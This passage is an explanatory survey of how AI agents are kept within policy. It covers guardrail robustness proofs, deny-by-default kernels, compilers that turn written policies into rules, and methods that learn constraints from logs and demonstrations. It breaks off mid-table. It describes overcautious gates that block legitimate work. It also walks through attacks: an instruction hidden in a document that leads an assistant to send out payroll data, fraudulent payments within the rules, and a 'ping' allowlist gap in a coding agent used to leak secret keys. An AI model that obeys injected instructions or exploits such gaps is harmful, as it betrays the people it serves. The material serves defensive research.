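In June 2026, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced a proof by one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev. In his summary, "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". A kernel's rules are also a finite set, so the proof might seem to place a logical limit on what they can cover.

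Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The argument considers the infinite set of prompts that a policy forbids and a checker that verifies proofs. It then goes as follows:

1. Choose a large number n. For a forbidden prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
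2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x. The program then outputs that x.
4. This program needs only about log₂ n bits plus a constant, which for large n is far less than n. If it ever produced an x, it would be a short program that outputs x, so the statement about x would be false.
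5. A reliable checker can therefore never accept a proof of the statement for any x, even though the statement is often true.

The unprovable statements are about the length of the programs that output a prompt. But a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing this length, and in the proof x already belongs to the set of prompts that the policy blocks, so the argument does not show that x would get through. The claim is also false as worded, because a guardrail that refuses every prompt is finite and cannot be evaded. A correct theorem would have to require the guardrail to let useful prompts through, and the proof never uses such a requirement.

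The claim may still be true in practice for filters that interpret language. Vassilev gives the example of a request to show how people break bank encryption, which could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Attackers can exploit this kind of ambiguity in endless ways.

Vassilev also applies the result to AI agents and lists policy engines that control actions among the guardrails it covers, but the result does not hold for rules about typed arguments. When the kernel compares a total of 1,100 with a cap of 1,000, no wording in a prompt can change the outcome, so the proof by induction that the cap holds is valid for every prompt an attacker could write. Arguments that contain free text, such as the body of an email, are different because a rule about their meaning needs a judge that interprets language.

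An attacker can still persuade the agent to make a harmful call that the rules permit, such as paying a fraudster exactly $1,000. The owner can reduce this gap in coverage by adding a rule. NIST's announcement is right, with or without the theorem, that organisations should keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly.

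### Deny by default

The main response to missing rules is to deny by default, so that the kernel blocks every call unless a rule permits it. Ng and colleagues recommend this, with a person deciding on unfamiliar actions. If the firm's software gains a tool for changing salaries, the assistant cannot use it until someone grants permission, even if nobody thought to forbid it.

Deny by default also makes omissions easier to notice. If the owner forgets a permission, the assistant fails to do part of its job and someone complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition goes unnoticed at least until harm occurs.

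However, the owner has to write the permissions, and they can have the same gaps as prohibitions. Suppose the owner permits payments of up to $1,000 a day to the firm's regular suppliers. This stops the stranger's fake invoice but not a payment for goods that never arrived, because the state still has no record of deliveries. A permission to email approved addresses still allows email to the mailing list. The two payments around midnight also go through if the fraudster has taken over a regular supplier's account.

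For some kinds of call, no list of permissions can avoid false blocks altogether. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers an agent that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each may run. A program must never perform a forbidden action. One program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and empty the firm's account if it finds one. This program is safe only if no such number exists, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since the eighteenth century.

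A program that runs for a million steps without incident may still do something unsafe on the next one. Pérez-Acle shows that if a list of permissions n bits long never admits an unsafe program, it must leave out some safe program of roughly n bits. A longer list can admit more safe programs, but never all of them. If each program has a time limit, the gatekeeper can always determine whether it is safe, but for some programs this takes nearly the whole limit.

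This result is about computation, since the gatekeeper has an exact definition of what is forbidden, unlike the kernel at Ben's firm. The result applies when a tool call contains a program to run, such as a shell script. A kernel that checks one payment at a time does not have to predict anything, because it can check each payment when the agent proposes it. Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs also suggest that difficult programs are rare unless someone constructs them deliberately.

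Pérez-Acle points out that a gatekeeper only needs a list that includes every program it must allow and excludes every program it must refuse. It can allow or refuse the rest, so it does not need to classify every program correctly. The owner still has to decide what the gatekeeper must allow.

### Measured costs

Studies from 2026 give some idea of how much legitimate work restrictive gates block. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) compares language models restrained only by a prompt with an architecture that decides separately whether to execute an agent's request. The architecture let through far fewer attempts to bypass the controls, but it also failed to execute legitimate requests more often. The following table includes this comparison and two results from other systems.

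| Source | Restriction | Legitimate items blocked | Harmful items let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* | Separate decision on execution | 6 of 54 requests (11.1%) | 9 of 117 bypass attempts (7.7%) |
| *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* | Prompt only | 1 of 30 requests (3.3%) | 53 of 59 bypass attempts (89.8%) |
| Ravindran and Deochake | Vetting of tools with all available evidence | 2 of 8 tools, with restrictions on the other 6 | 1 of 8 malicious tools, with restrictions |
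| Zhang | Blocking by broad category of tool | 15 of 24 permitted actions | 20 unauthorised effects |

The first two rows come from different sets of cases, so the comparison between them is only approximate. The category filter in the last row refused most of the permitted actions yet allowed as many unauthorised effects as the plain wrapper did, which shows that blocking more does not always make an agent safer. Zhang designed the filter as a simple baseline, so more sophisticated filters may do much better.

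Counting refused calls can also miss some of the disruption to legitimate work. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tests a proxy that hides every tool an agent is not authorised to use. The proxy never refused an authorised call, but Qwen 2.5 7B completed only 48.6% of 140 legitimate requests with it, compared with 59.3% when the model could see all the tools. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 73.6% without the proxy to 82.1% with it. Hiding tools changed the models' choices in ways that a log of refusals would not record.

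False blocks are less common when permissions are more precise. In Zhang's tests, the full Agent libOS blocked none of the 119 permitted actions. Its permissions can name individual files, code repositories and outside services, whereas the category filter had to accept or reject whole types of tool. But whoever runs the system must decide which permissions to grant, and a precise list takes more work to write than a broad one.

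## Turning written policies into enforceable rules

Many organisations already have a written policy, so they don't have to start a list of permissions from scratch. An airline, for example, may give its customer-service staff several pages of rules on refunds and changes. Rule extraction turns a policy written in ordinary language into predicates that a kernel can check. The people who wrote the policy have already decided what the rules should be, so the software's task is to translate them.

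Several recent systems use language models to translate written policies into rules. Their developers often test them on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under a written policy. Some of the extracted rules cannot work at all, while others work but enforce something different from what the policy meant. The second kind is much harder to find.

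### Four passes from text to rules

*NOMOS*, a preprint from the company Corners, gives an unusually detailed account of what goes wrong. Its compiler works in four passes:

1. **Parse.** A program splits the policy into clauses and records the section each one came from.
2. **Extract.** A language model reads each clause and proposes candidate rules of the form "block these tools when this condition holds". It does this five times, and a rule must appear in most of the five runs to survive.
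3. **Resolve.** A program compares each candidate with the list of tools and their arguments, then repairs or rejects defective candidates.
4. **Materialize.** A program writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from, and reports every repair and rejection.

Only the extraction pass calls a language model. For example, it turns the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the tool update_reservation_flights whenever the predicate cabin_is_basic_economy is true. The model chooses the predicate from 34 that the developers had already prepared for three kinds of customer service, and it decides which tools the rule should cover. For each predicate, the developers also supplied the code that evaluates it and listed the arguments it reads and the tools that can change its value.

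The fixed vocabulary makes the rules easy to check, but a clause cannot become a rule unless someone has written a suitable predicate. The developers ran into this problem with the Slack tasks in AgentDojo, which has no written policies, so they wrote one. Their original vocabulary could not express whether the user had named a particular web address, and 18.1% of attacks succeeded. After they added two conditions and another check, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 14.3% of legitimate tasks, compared with 90.5% without a gate. The new rules allowed only links and channels that the user had named, while ordinary work in Slack often involves ones that the agent finds in a message.

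### Candidates that could not work

The model proposed 79 candidate rules for the airline policy and 53 for the retail policy. The resolve pass found structural defects in 29 of the airline candidates (36.7%) and 7 of the retail candidates (13.2%). The defective candidates named real tools but could not work properly.

The retail policy, for instance, requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete. That included the two tools the agent uses to authenticate customers, which look them up by email or by name and zip code, so no conversation could have got past the first step. The compiler repaired the rule by removing those two tools from it.

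| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | Authentication must come before authentication | 0 | 4 |
| A confirmation rule covers tools that only read data | The customer must approve a check of a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
| The predicate reads an argument that the tool lacks | A test about travel insurance covers the tool for changing flights | 8 | 1 |
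| No available tool can satisfy the rule | The rule demands authentication, but the airline agent has no tool for it | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool, and the compiler cannot narrow it | A rule about one kind of request applies to all requests | 11 | 2 |

Only 10 of the 79 airline candidates and 5 of the 53 retail candidates became separate rules in the gate. These counts are a poor measure of the model's accuracy, because it had read each policy five times. The compiler merged 42 airline and 45 retail candidates as duplicates. It rejected another 27 airline and 3 retail candidates, a few of them because they appeared in too few runs.

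To find out what the checks contributed, the developers compiled a separate batch of candidates without the checks. Of the resulting rules, 8 of the 14 for the airline and 3 of the 5 for retail could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. One of its rules required authentication before any of the airline's 14 tools could be used, which would have blocked every call.

The compiler checks each rule separately for such deadlocks, so it can miss a pair of rules that each block the tools needed to satisfy the other.

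### Replaying old conversations

A rule can also pass every structural check and still forbid what the policy requires. While developing the compiler, the team tried it on a telephone company's policy, which required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one.

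The developers detect rules like this by replaying them over recorded conversations from an agent that had no gate. In the conversations that ended successfully, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests but none of the 44 calls to the other tool it covered, which reactivates a phone line. The developers therefore had to remove only the payment tool from the rule.

This test flags a rule when the rule would refuse at least 90% of the calls to some tool in successful conversations. A rule that refuses a third of legitimate calls therefore passes. A rule that is too weak also passes, since it refuses very little.

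### Fewer violations, measured by other rules

The developers tested the compiled rules with Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model, on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, each repeated four or five times. They measured violations with a separate, handwritten set of 16 airline rules and 11 retail rules, because checking the agent against the gate's own rules would have been circular. The table shows how many of the calls that changed data broke at least one of these handwritten rules.

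| Policy | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The gate refused 226 attempted changes on the airline tasks, so the agent made only a third as many changes as it did without the gate. It completed 47.6% of the tasks, compared with 39.2% without the gate. That difference could be due to chance, although the improvement was statistically significant on stricter measures that required the agent to succeed at the same task two, three or four times. Completion of retail tasks hardly changed.

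Part of the reduction depends on how one reads a single sentence. Both policies require the agent to list the details of a change and get the customer's "yes" before making it. The hand-written checker requires a new "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can instead cover several changes that the agent has listed together, the violation rates without the gate drop to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop. The gate still lowers them to 2.6% and 5.3%.

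The measured violation rate also depends on which policy clauses the checker covers. An audit found that the checker had missed a refund to the wrong card and exchanges of an item for an identical one. After the developers added checks for both, the retail violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, because the compiler had given the gate no rule for either clause.

### Rules that work but mean something else

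The resolve pass can check that a predicate fits a tool, but it does not compare the rule with the meaning of the clause. For example, the rule about basic economy bookings passes every check but is too strict. The airline's policy lets these customers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights, but the agent uses the same tool to change flights and cabins, so the rule blocks both.

The developers found at least four such false blocks after another language model reviewed the rule's decisions. Their hand-written checker could not have revealed them, because the person who wrote it had made the same mistake. In a replay, the checker agreed with all 228 refusals by the compiled airline rules.

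Other rules are too weak. A policy for a travel assistant allowed a new calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants. The compiled rule checked only whether the user had requested some change. One user had asked the agent to send an email, so the gate let the agent create a calendar event that an attacker had requested. In another translation of the same policy, the model chose a predicate that checks the title, which would have blocked the call.

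The compiler can also miss a clause when it translates a policy into rules. It drew candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Some sections may contain nothing that a rule about tool calls could enforce, but no error message appears when a clause is lost. Of the 40 retail violations that remained with the gate in place, 21 fell under the clauses on refunds and identical exchanges.

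### Rules about earlier events

A rule that checks each call on its own cannot stop calls that are harmful only in combination. Suppose the email-and-payments assistant reads a supplier's document, opens the payroll file and then proposes an email to someone outside the firm. An instruction hidden in the document may have caused the assistant to try to send out the payroll data.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system first circulated as PCAS. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result, along with the earlier events that may have influenced each one. Developers write policies in Datalog, a logic language from database research. They can define an event as tainted if it contains untrusted input or depends on another tainted event, and define events that carry secrets in the same way. A single rule then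 blocks any external message that is tainted and carries a secret. These definitions cover chains of influence of any length, and evaluating a Datalog policy always finishes with a decision.

FORGE treats everything in a model's message history as a possible influence on its next message. So once the assistant has both the supplier's document and the payroll file in its history, this rule blocks every email to an outsider, even one unrelated to either document. Someone also has to specify which files are sensitive and which sources to distrust.

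*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from the written specifications of skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that extend what an agent can do. In one recorded run, an agent processing video from a car estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate to identify moving objects without first doing the required check. Every call was valid, and the final output passed its format check. VIGIL detects the omission by applying the general rule "validate an artifact before using it" to that estimate. A solver then determines whether the next call would break the rule.

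*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's complete plan before the agent calls any tool. For example, an airline agent might plan to cancel a booking because the customer made it less than 24 hours ago. If the policy also requires checking that the customer has not already taken one of the flights, and the plan omits this step, a verifier rejects the plan. The agent can then correct the plan before changing anything. A monitor also checks each call as the agent makes it, since the agent may depart from its plan.

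### Who checks the translation

These logical methods enforce the formal rules, so they do not help if the language model misread the policy. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest towards proving that generated rules are correct. Its system uses a language model to write a Python function that allows or refuses actions, along with a contract listing the conditions that must hold before the function runs and when it finishes. The system asks the user about ambiguities and runs automatically generated tests. A program called Nagini then tries to prove that the function satisfies the contract, and the model revises its work if the proof fails.

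The model wrote both the function and the contract, so if it misread the daily cap as a limit on each payment, it may have made the same mistake in both. Nagini can then prove that the function matches the contract, even though the assistant can still exceed the daily cap.

Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on users confirming that the contract matches what they intended. If no user is available, the system chooses the most plausible interpretation of anything ambiguous. At runtime, a language model also reads the agent's data and fills in the function's arguments, a step the proof doesn't cover.

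FORGE can also use a language model to translate a policy, but Palumbo and colleagues say the translation has no formal guarantee. They check that every relevant requirement in the text has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the text. Programs can search the rules for contradictions and redundancy, and *NOMOS* reports that people also reviewed the translations. When a check fails, someone has to decide whether the translation is wrong or the policy is ambiguous.

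Soteria relies more on people. A language model drafts the rules, then He and colleagues inspect the drafts and write missing rules by hand. They also go through the policy clause by clause to confirm that every clause about changing data has a formal rule if the record of tool calls contains enough information to enforce it. This takes work, but the check can reveal a clause that has no rule, and the same rules then apply to every task in that field.

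Two other systems use tests or automated analysis. The compiler in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025) attaches code to each tool to check calls before the agent makes them. According to *NOMOS*, the compiler rewrites this code until it passes tests based on examples from a language model. The system in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* translates instructions into Cedar, a policy language whose analyser can find rules that conflict or have no effect. Neither method reliably detects when a model misreads a policy consistently. If a model misreads a daily limit as a limit on each payment, its test examples are likely to repeat the mistake.

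### What the test results measure

The main results look strong, but they answer different questions.

| Source | Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miculicich and colleagues | Four kinds of attack on agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash | A language model that judged actions directly stopped every attack; agents completed 40.2% of tasks | VeriGuard stopped every attack; agents completed 63.3% |
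| Palumbo and colleagues | All τ²-bench airline and retail tasks, with three models | With the policy only in the prompt, agents completed 74.7% and 86.3% | With FORGE as well, they completed 81.5% and 87.4% |
| He and colleagues | 207 tasks from three benchmarks, with four models | Other methods followed the formal rules in at most 93% of cases | Soteria followed them in 100%, with 1.7 times the average task success of the best alternatives |
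| Li and colleagues | 152 labelled runs | The best alternative scored 15.8 points lower on a measure combining both kinds of error | VIGIL found 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct |

In this test, VeriGuard let agents continue more of their legitimate work than the simpler judge did. Both stopped every attack, so the test cannot show that formal proof improves security. When Miculicich and colleagues added the parts of VeriGuard one at a time, successful attacks apparently fell to zero before they added the proof. VeriGuard's decisions were 100% accurate on one access-control benchmark and at least 95.1% accurate on another.

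A working monitor should achieve Soteria's 100% conformance, because He and colleagues define conformance as following the formal rules, and the monitor blocks any call that would break them. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well those rules represent the policy. The improvement in task success is more informative, because a monitor that only blocks calls can leave an agent stuck.

FORGE's improvement depended heavily on the choice of tasks. *NOMOS* reports that an earlier version raised success from 58% to 98% on six selected tasks, a much larger gain than on the full set. In AgentDojo, adding FORGE to an existing defence reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced completion of legitimate tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%.

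Li and colleagues also applied VIGIL to 216 runs of real skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, and confirmed violations in 34. They traced one problem to a defect in how the specifications of NVIDIA's skills fit together, so the written policy itself needed correcting. NVIDIA's maintainer acknowledged the defect.

### Agreement on every call

Let T(s, a) be the written policy's verdict on call a in state s, either "allow" or "block", and let F(s, a) be the verdict of the formal rules. The translation is correct if

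T(s, a) = F(s, a) for every state s and every call a.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google and several universities and companies, argues that generated policies should come with a proof that they enforce the intended constraints. It calls verifying this an open research problem.

The main obstacle is that no program can calculate T directly. A program can evaluate F, but evaluating the text requires someone to interpret it. If a developer uses a language model to interpret it, the model produces another translation that may be wrong.

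In the audit of the checker in *NOMOS*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 159 calls against the clauses that the checker was supposed to represent, and disagreed with the checker on 77. Of these disagreements, 43 came from different interpretations of the policy, mostly about how many changes one "yes" could cover. The developers attributed 30 others to the model's mistakes about facts in the conversation and 3 to violations the checker had missed, and they could not resolve the last one. The sample deliberately included many suspected violations, so ordinary calls would probably cause less disagreement.

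There are also too many cases for people to review. With whole-dollar amounts, even the daily cap of $1,000 involves about a million combinations of the amount already paid and the next payment, for each recipient. A developer can test a sample, but an attacker will look for the cases the rule gets wrong. Claude Code, an agent for programmers, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its developers had mistakenly allowed "ping" without approval. An attacker could make the agent send secret keys out of the programmer's machine by putting them into the address that "ping" looked up.

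AI agents add another difficulty because they may receive a new task in every conversation. A developer can list the permissions a phone app needs before anyone installs it, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that an agent's permissions need to change with its task. Someone would then have to check a new translation for each task.

A program can at least compare two formal translations and search for a call on which they differ. Suppose one version of the daily cap starts counting at midnight and another counts payments over the previous 24 hours. The program might find two $1,000 payments on either side of midnight. The owner could then say whether both should be allowed, without reading either formula. But the comparison can't reveal a mistake that both translations share, as with the airline's cabin upgrades.

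### When the written policy is wrong

Even a perfect translation preserves the mistakes in the policy. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, distinguish the written policy from the required policy, which gives the decisions that the organisation actually wants. A policy gap is the set of states and calls on which these two disagree. An agent can follow its instructions exactly and still do the wrong thing in such a case. Choi and colleagues found three kinds of gap in airline and retail policies:

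| Kind of gap | Written policy | Required policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear scope | Travel insurance gives a full refund when a customer cancels for health or weather reasons | Insurance also covers other legitimate unforeseen circumstances |
| Missing exception | A customer may exchange an item for a different version of the same product | A customer with a defective item may receive an identical one |
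| False condition | An eligible customer may receive compensation for a delay if they also want to change or cancel the booking | The customer may receive compensation whether or not they want a change |

Choi and colleagues found these gaps in existing τ-bench tasks by studying the ones that four leading models consistently failed. For some tasks, the expected answer contradicted the policy document. A benchmark's maintainers would normally treat this as a labelling error and change the answer to match the document. Choi and colleagues instead kept the answer as the required policy, treated the document as flawed, and wrote a clarification to resolve each gap.

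They then created three variants of each affected task. One removed unrelated complications, another changed the customer or item, and the third added distractions or a further request. These 21 extra airline tasks and 9 extra retail tasks could show whether an agent had learned a general correction or only the answer to one case.

PolicyBank repairs an agent's understanding of the policy in a loop:

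1. It builds an initial memory from the policy documents, the database structure and the tool descriptions.
2. The agent consults this memory while it works on a task.
3. A trusted developer marks the outcome as right or wrong, and may add an explanation such as "compensation should have been offered".
4. A second AI system compares this feedback with the agent's actions and revises the stored conditions for using each tool.

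Existing memory methods almost never succeeded on tasks with policy gaps, because they treat the written policy as correct and help the agent follow it more skilfully. At best, PolicyBank closed 82% of the performance gap between the agent and a "human oracle", the standard for a properly corrected policy. The test covered only a few policy gaps, all from two customer-service policies.

PolicyBank stores its corrections in ordinary language for the agent to interpret, so the agent can still ignore or misread them. A developer would have to translate them into formal rules before a kernel could enforce them. Choi and colleagues see PolicyBank and enforcement systems as complementary, with PolicyBank improving the policy and a separate program enforcing it.

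The corrections also depend on a developer who already knows what the organisation wants. The developer has to recognise a wrong outcome, but doesn't have to rewrite the policy or find the faulty sentence. Developers can disagree about which outcomes are wrong. The hand-written checker in *NOMOS* follows the written retail policy and counts an exchange for an identical item as a violation. Choi and colleagues count the same exchange as correct when the item is defective. Only someone who can speak for the shop can decide which rule the kernel should enforce.

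## Learning rules from logs, demonstrations and labelled examples

Many owners have never written a policy for their agent, but they have records of what it has done. A program can learn rules from these records. The quality of the rules depends mostly on whether people add nothing to the records, confirm that the recorded behaviour is good, or label each run as safe or unsafe.

### Regularities in logs

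Daikon, a tool that Michael Ernst and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, needs only recorded runs. It records the values of a program's variables each time the program enters or leaves a procedure. It then substitutes those variables into a fixed list of templates, such as "x is at most c", "x is never zero" and "x equals y". It discards every resulting predicate that a recorded value violates, and the ones that remain are regularities observed in the runs.

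Some predicates hold in every observation only by chance, so Daikon also estimates how likely that is. For example, if a variable x could take any of 20 equally likely values, including zero, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing no zeros in ten observations, so their absence would be weak evidence that "x is never zero". With a hundred observations, the chance would fall to 0.6%, making the predicate worth reporting.

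But a pattern can be too consistent to be luck and still not be a rule that anyone wants. Suppose the email-and-payments assistant's logs cover 1,000 days, and it never sent more than 20 emails in a day. The rule "at most 20 emails a day" fits the whole log, but the log would be the same whether the owner had forbidden more, the email provider had refused to send more, or the firm had never needed more.

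If the firm's habits stay the same, the chance that tomorrow breaks the 1,000-day record is at most 1 in 1,001. The chance that some day in the next 1,000 breaks it can be as high as one half, because the busiest of all 2,000 days is equally likely to fall in either period. A kernel that enforced the limit could therefore easily cause a false block even if nothing changed. It would certainly cause one if the firm had to recall a product and warn 300 customers in an afternoon.

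A harmful pattern can be just as regular. Suppose the assistant was set up to copy every payslip to a bookkeeper who has since left the firm. The bookkeeper's address appears on every payslip email in the log, so no run violates the predicate "the bookkeeper receives a copy". A kernel that enforced this predicate would block any payslip email that wasn't copied to the former employee.

In *Mining Specifications* (2002), Ammons, Bodik and Larus assumed that most recorded behaviour is correct. Their tool records how programs call a software library, drops rare sequences of calls, and summarises the common ones as a state machine. This approach is reasonable for mature software, which mostly works, and the tool helped to find serious bugs.

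The approach fails when the mistake is the common behaviour. If the assistant checked 990 of 1,000 invoices against an order before paying, such a tool could learn to require the check. If it checked only ten, the tool would learn that paying without a check is normal. Rare behaviour can also be legitimate. The firm may pay its tax bill once a year, and a rule based on common behaviour could block that payment. Someone has to decide how rare a sequence must be before the tool treats it as a mistake.

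### Constraints from good demonstrations

In inverse constraint learning, the learner receives demonstrations that people vouch for, along with the reward for each course of action. If the demonstrator repeatedly passes up options with higher rewards, the learner infers that a constraint forbids them. This suits tasks where experts follow rules they cannot put into words. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes this situation as common.

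Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to find the most likely constraints. They assume that demonstrators usually choose well but sometimes settle for less, so that the probability of a permitted course of action x is proportional to exp(R(x)), where R is the reward. For a set of demonstrations D and a set of constraints C, the likelihood is

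P(D | C) = ∏ I_C(x) · exp(R(x)) / Z(C),

where the product runs over every x in D. I_C(x) is 1 if C permits x and 0 if it forbids x. Z(C) is the sum of exp(R(x)) over every course of action that C permits.

Suppose an owner can buy paper from three suppliers. Buying from Ashby, the cheapest, earns a reward of 2, buying from Birch earns 1 and buying from Crane earns 0. The owner always buys from Crane.

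| Suppliers that C forbids | Z(C) | Probability that one purchase is from Crane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.39 + 2.72 + 1 = 11.11 | 9% |
| Birch | 7.39 + 1 = 8.39 | 12% |
| Ashby | 2.72 + 1 = 3.72 | 27% |
| Ashby and Birch | 1 | 100% |

Forbidding both explains the purchases best. In general, the most likely constraints rule out as many attractive alternatives as possible without ruling out any demonstration. But if the learner can forbid anything, the best-scoring answer is to forbid everything that nobody demonstrated, which would include a good fourth supplier.

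Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time and stopping when the next one would improve the fit by less than a threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes other methods that subtract a penalty for the size of the constraint set, with a weight set by hand. In both cases, a person chooses how readily the learner marks something as forbidden.

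### Several explanations for the same purchases

Preferring small sets of constraints does not always single out one set. Suppose Ashby and Birch are both foreign firms, and both demand payment in advance. "Never buy from abroad" and "never pay in advance" then forbid the same two suppliers, so they have the same likelihood however many times the owner buys from Crane. The two rules differ only for other suppliers, such as a foreign one that accepts payment on delivery.

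The owner may also have no such rule. Perhaps Ashby's and Birch's paper jams the printer, and the mistake is in the reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so researchers usually assume they know the reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner needs this kind of outside assumption.

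More demonstrations can help if someone chooses them well. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes a program that selects starting points and goals for which a new demonstration would be informative. In simulations and on real hardware, it learned constraints more accurately than a version that selected starting points and goals at random. For the paper supplier, the equivalent would be to ask what the owner would do if a foreign firm offered payment on delivery.

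Scobee and Sastry tested their method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three squares outside the obstacle and missed some inside it. Lowering the threshold enough to include the missed squares might have added more false ones.

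The demonstrations must also contain no violations. If the owner bought from Ashby once by mistake, any ban on Ashby would make I_C zero for that purchase, so the learner could never infer the ban. Scobee and Sastry list this requirement among the limitations they hoped to relax.

A more important limitation for a safety kernel is that demonstrations provide evidence of a rule only when breaking it would have helped the demonstrator. In a simulated grid, Scobee and Sastry's method did not infer that moving diagonally up and to the left was forbidden, because demonstrators heading for the goal would rarely have moved that way anyway. Similarly, the owner has never emailed the payroll file to a stranger, but doing so would not help the firm, so the learner can explain the absence of such emails without inferring a ban. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions may still try to send one.

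### Simulating the paths that experts avoided

A newer method, CF-KKT, learns more complicated constraints without anyone having to break them. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) base it on a short proof in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. The proof assumes that an expert always takes the permitted path with the highest reward. If another path from the same point would bring more reward, even after counting what the expert could gain afterwards, that path must break a constraint, because otherwise the expert would have taken it.

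CF-KKT first learns from the expert's demonstrations how actions change the world. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and simulates the resulting paths. If a changed path seems to earn more reward than the original, the method treats it as a likely violation. A neural network learns to mark these paths as forbidden and the expert's paths as permitted. The training also uses a mathematical condition on the best permitted choice. If a small change to that choice would still increase the reward, a constraint must forbid the change.

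The researchers tested CF-KKT on four simulated mazes, measuring the overlap between the real forbidden area and the area each method marked as forbidden, where 1 is perfect agreement. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learned from runs that might contain violations. Fixing the marked area at 15% of the map for every method made the task easier. The test therefore measured how well the methods located the forbidden area, but not whether they could work out its size.

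CF-KKT also reduced violations on five simulated robot tasks by 34.6% to 96.8% compared with ICSDICE. On one task with a four-legged robot, the average fell from 82.3 to 15.3 violations in 1,000 steps. This is a large improvement for a method that saw only safe behaviour, but a kernel could not rely on rules that still allowed about 15 violations.

A related method, given the form of the constraint, could sometimes find the number from a single demonstration. For a simulated running robot, it placed a boundary at −2.98 when the true value was −3.0. For the four-legged robot, it found −2.05 instead of −3.0, probably because the demonstration was further from optimal. A similar method might recover the assistant's daily cap of $1,000 if someone specified that a cap existed and the owner often paid right up to it. An owner who never wanted to pay anyone more than $600 would provide no evidence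 of where the cap lay.

### Repairing rules with safe and unsafe labels

Labels provide evidence that good demonstrations cannot, because they include examples of what the agent should not do. Users already produce some labels when they approve or reject an agent's tool calls. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, use such labels to repair rules that experts have already written. AutoSpec repeats four steps:

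1. It applies the current rules to labelled runs and collects the mistakes, both safe runs that the rules flag and unsafe runs that they miss.
2. It uses inductive logic programming, a technique for learning logical rules from examples, to find the simplest combination of predicates that separates the missed unsafe runs from the wrongly flagged safe ones.
3. It uses those predicates to edit the rules. It can add a condition, an exception or an alternative, or remove a condition.
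4. It tests the edited versions on the labelled runs and keeps the best one if it improves on the current rules.

In the main example, the starting rule flags every script that makes a network call. This catches nine safe scripts that were only using a package manager, a program that downloads and installs software. AutoSpec finds that the predicate is_pkg_mgr distinguishes them and adds an exception. In the next round, it finds an unsafe script that the rule missed. The script stole login details but reached the network through another program, so the predicate for network calls was false. AutoSpec adds an alternative that flags any script that reads login details and contacts an outside host. The final rule is

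(net_call ∧ ¬is_pkg_mgr) ∨ (rd_cred ∧ ext_host).

A person can read this rule and notice its risks. For example, the exception for package managers could let through a script that installs a malicious package if none of the labelled runs included one. In a small study, ten practitioners rated AutoSpec's rules 4.83 out of 5 for how easy they were to improve, compared with 2.73 for a language model that classified runs directly.

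### AutoSpec's results

Ma and colleagues used 291 labelled runs, 191 from agents that execute code and 100 from simulated household robots. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged runs that are unsafe with the share of unsafe runs that the rules flag. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Code: F1 | Code: false blocks / missed violations | Robots: F1 | Robots: false blocks / missed violations |
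|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' original rules | 0.698 | 31 / 1 | 0.493 | 0 / 35 |
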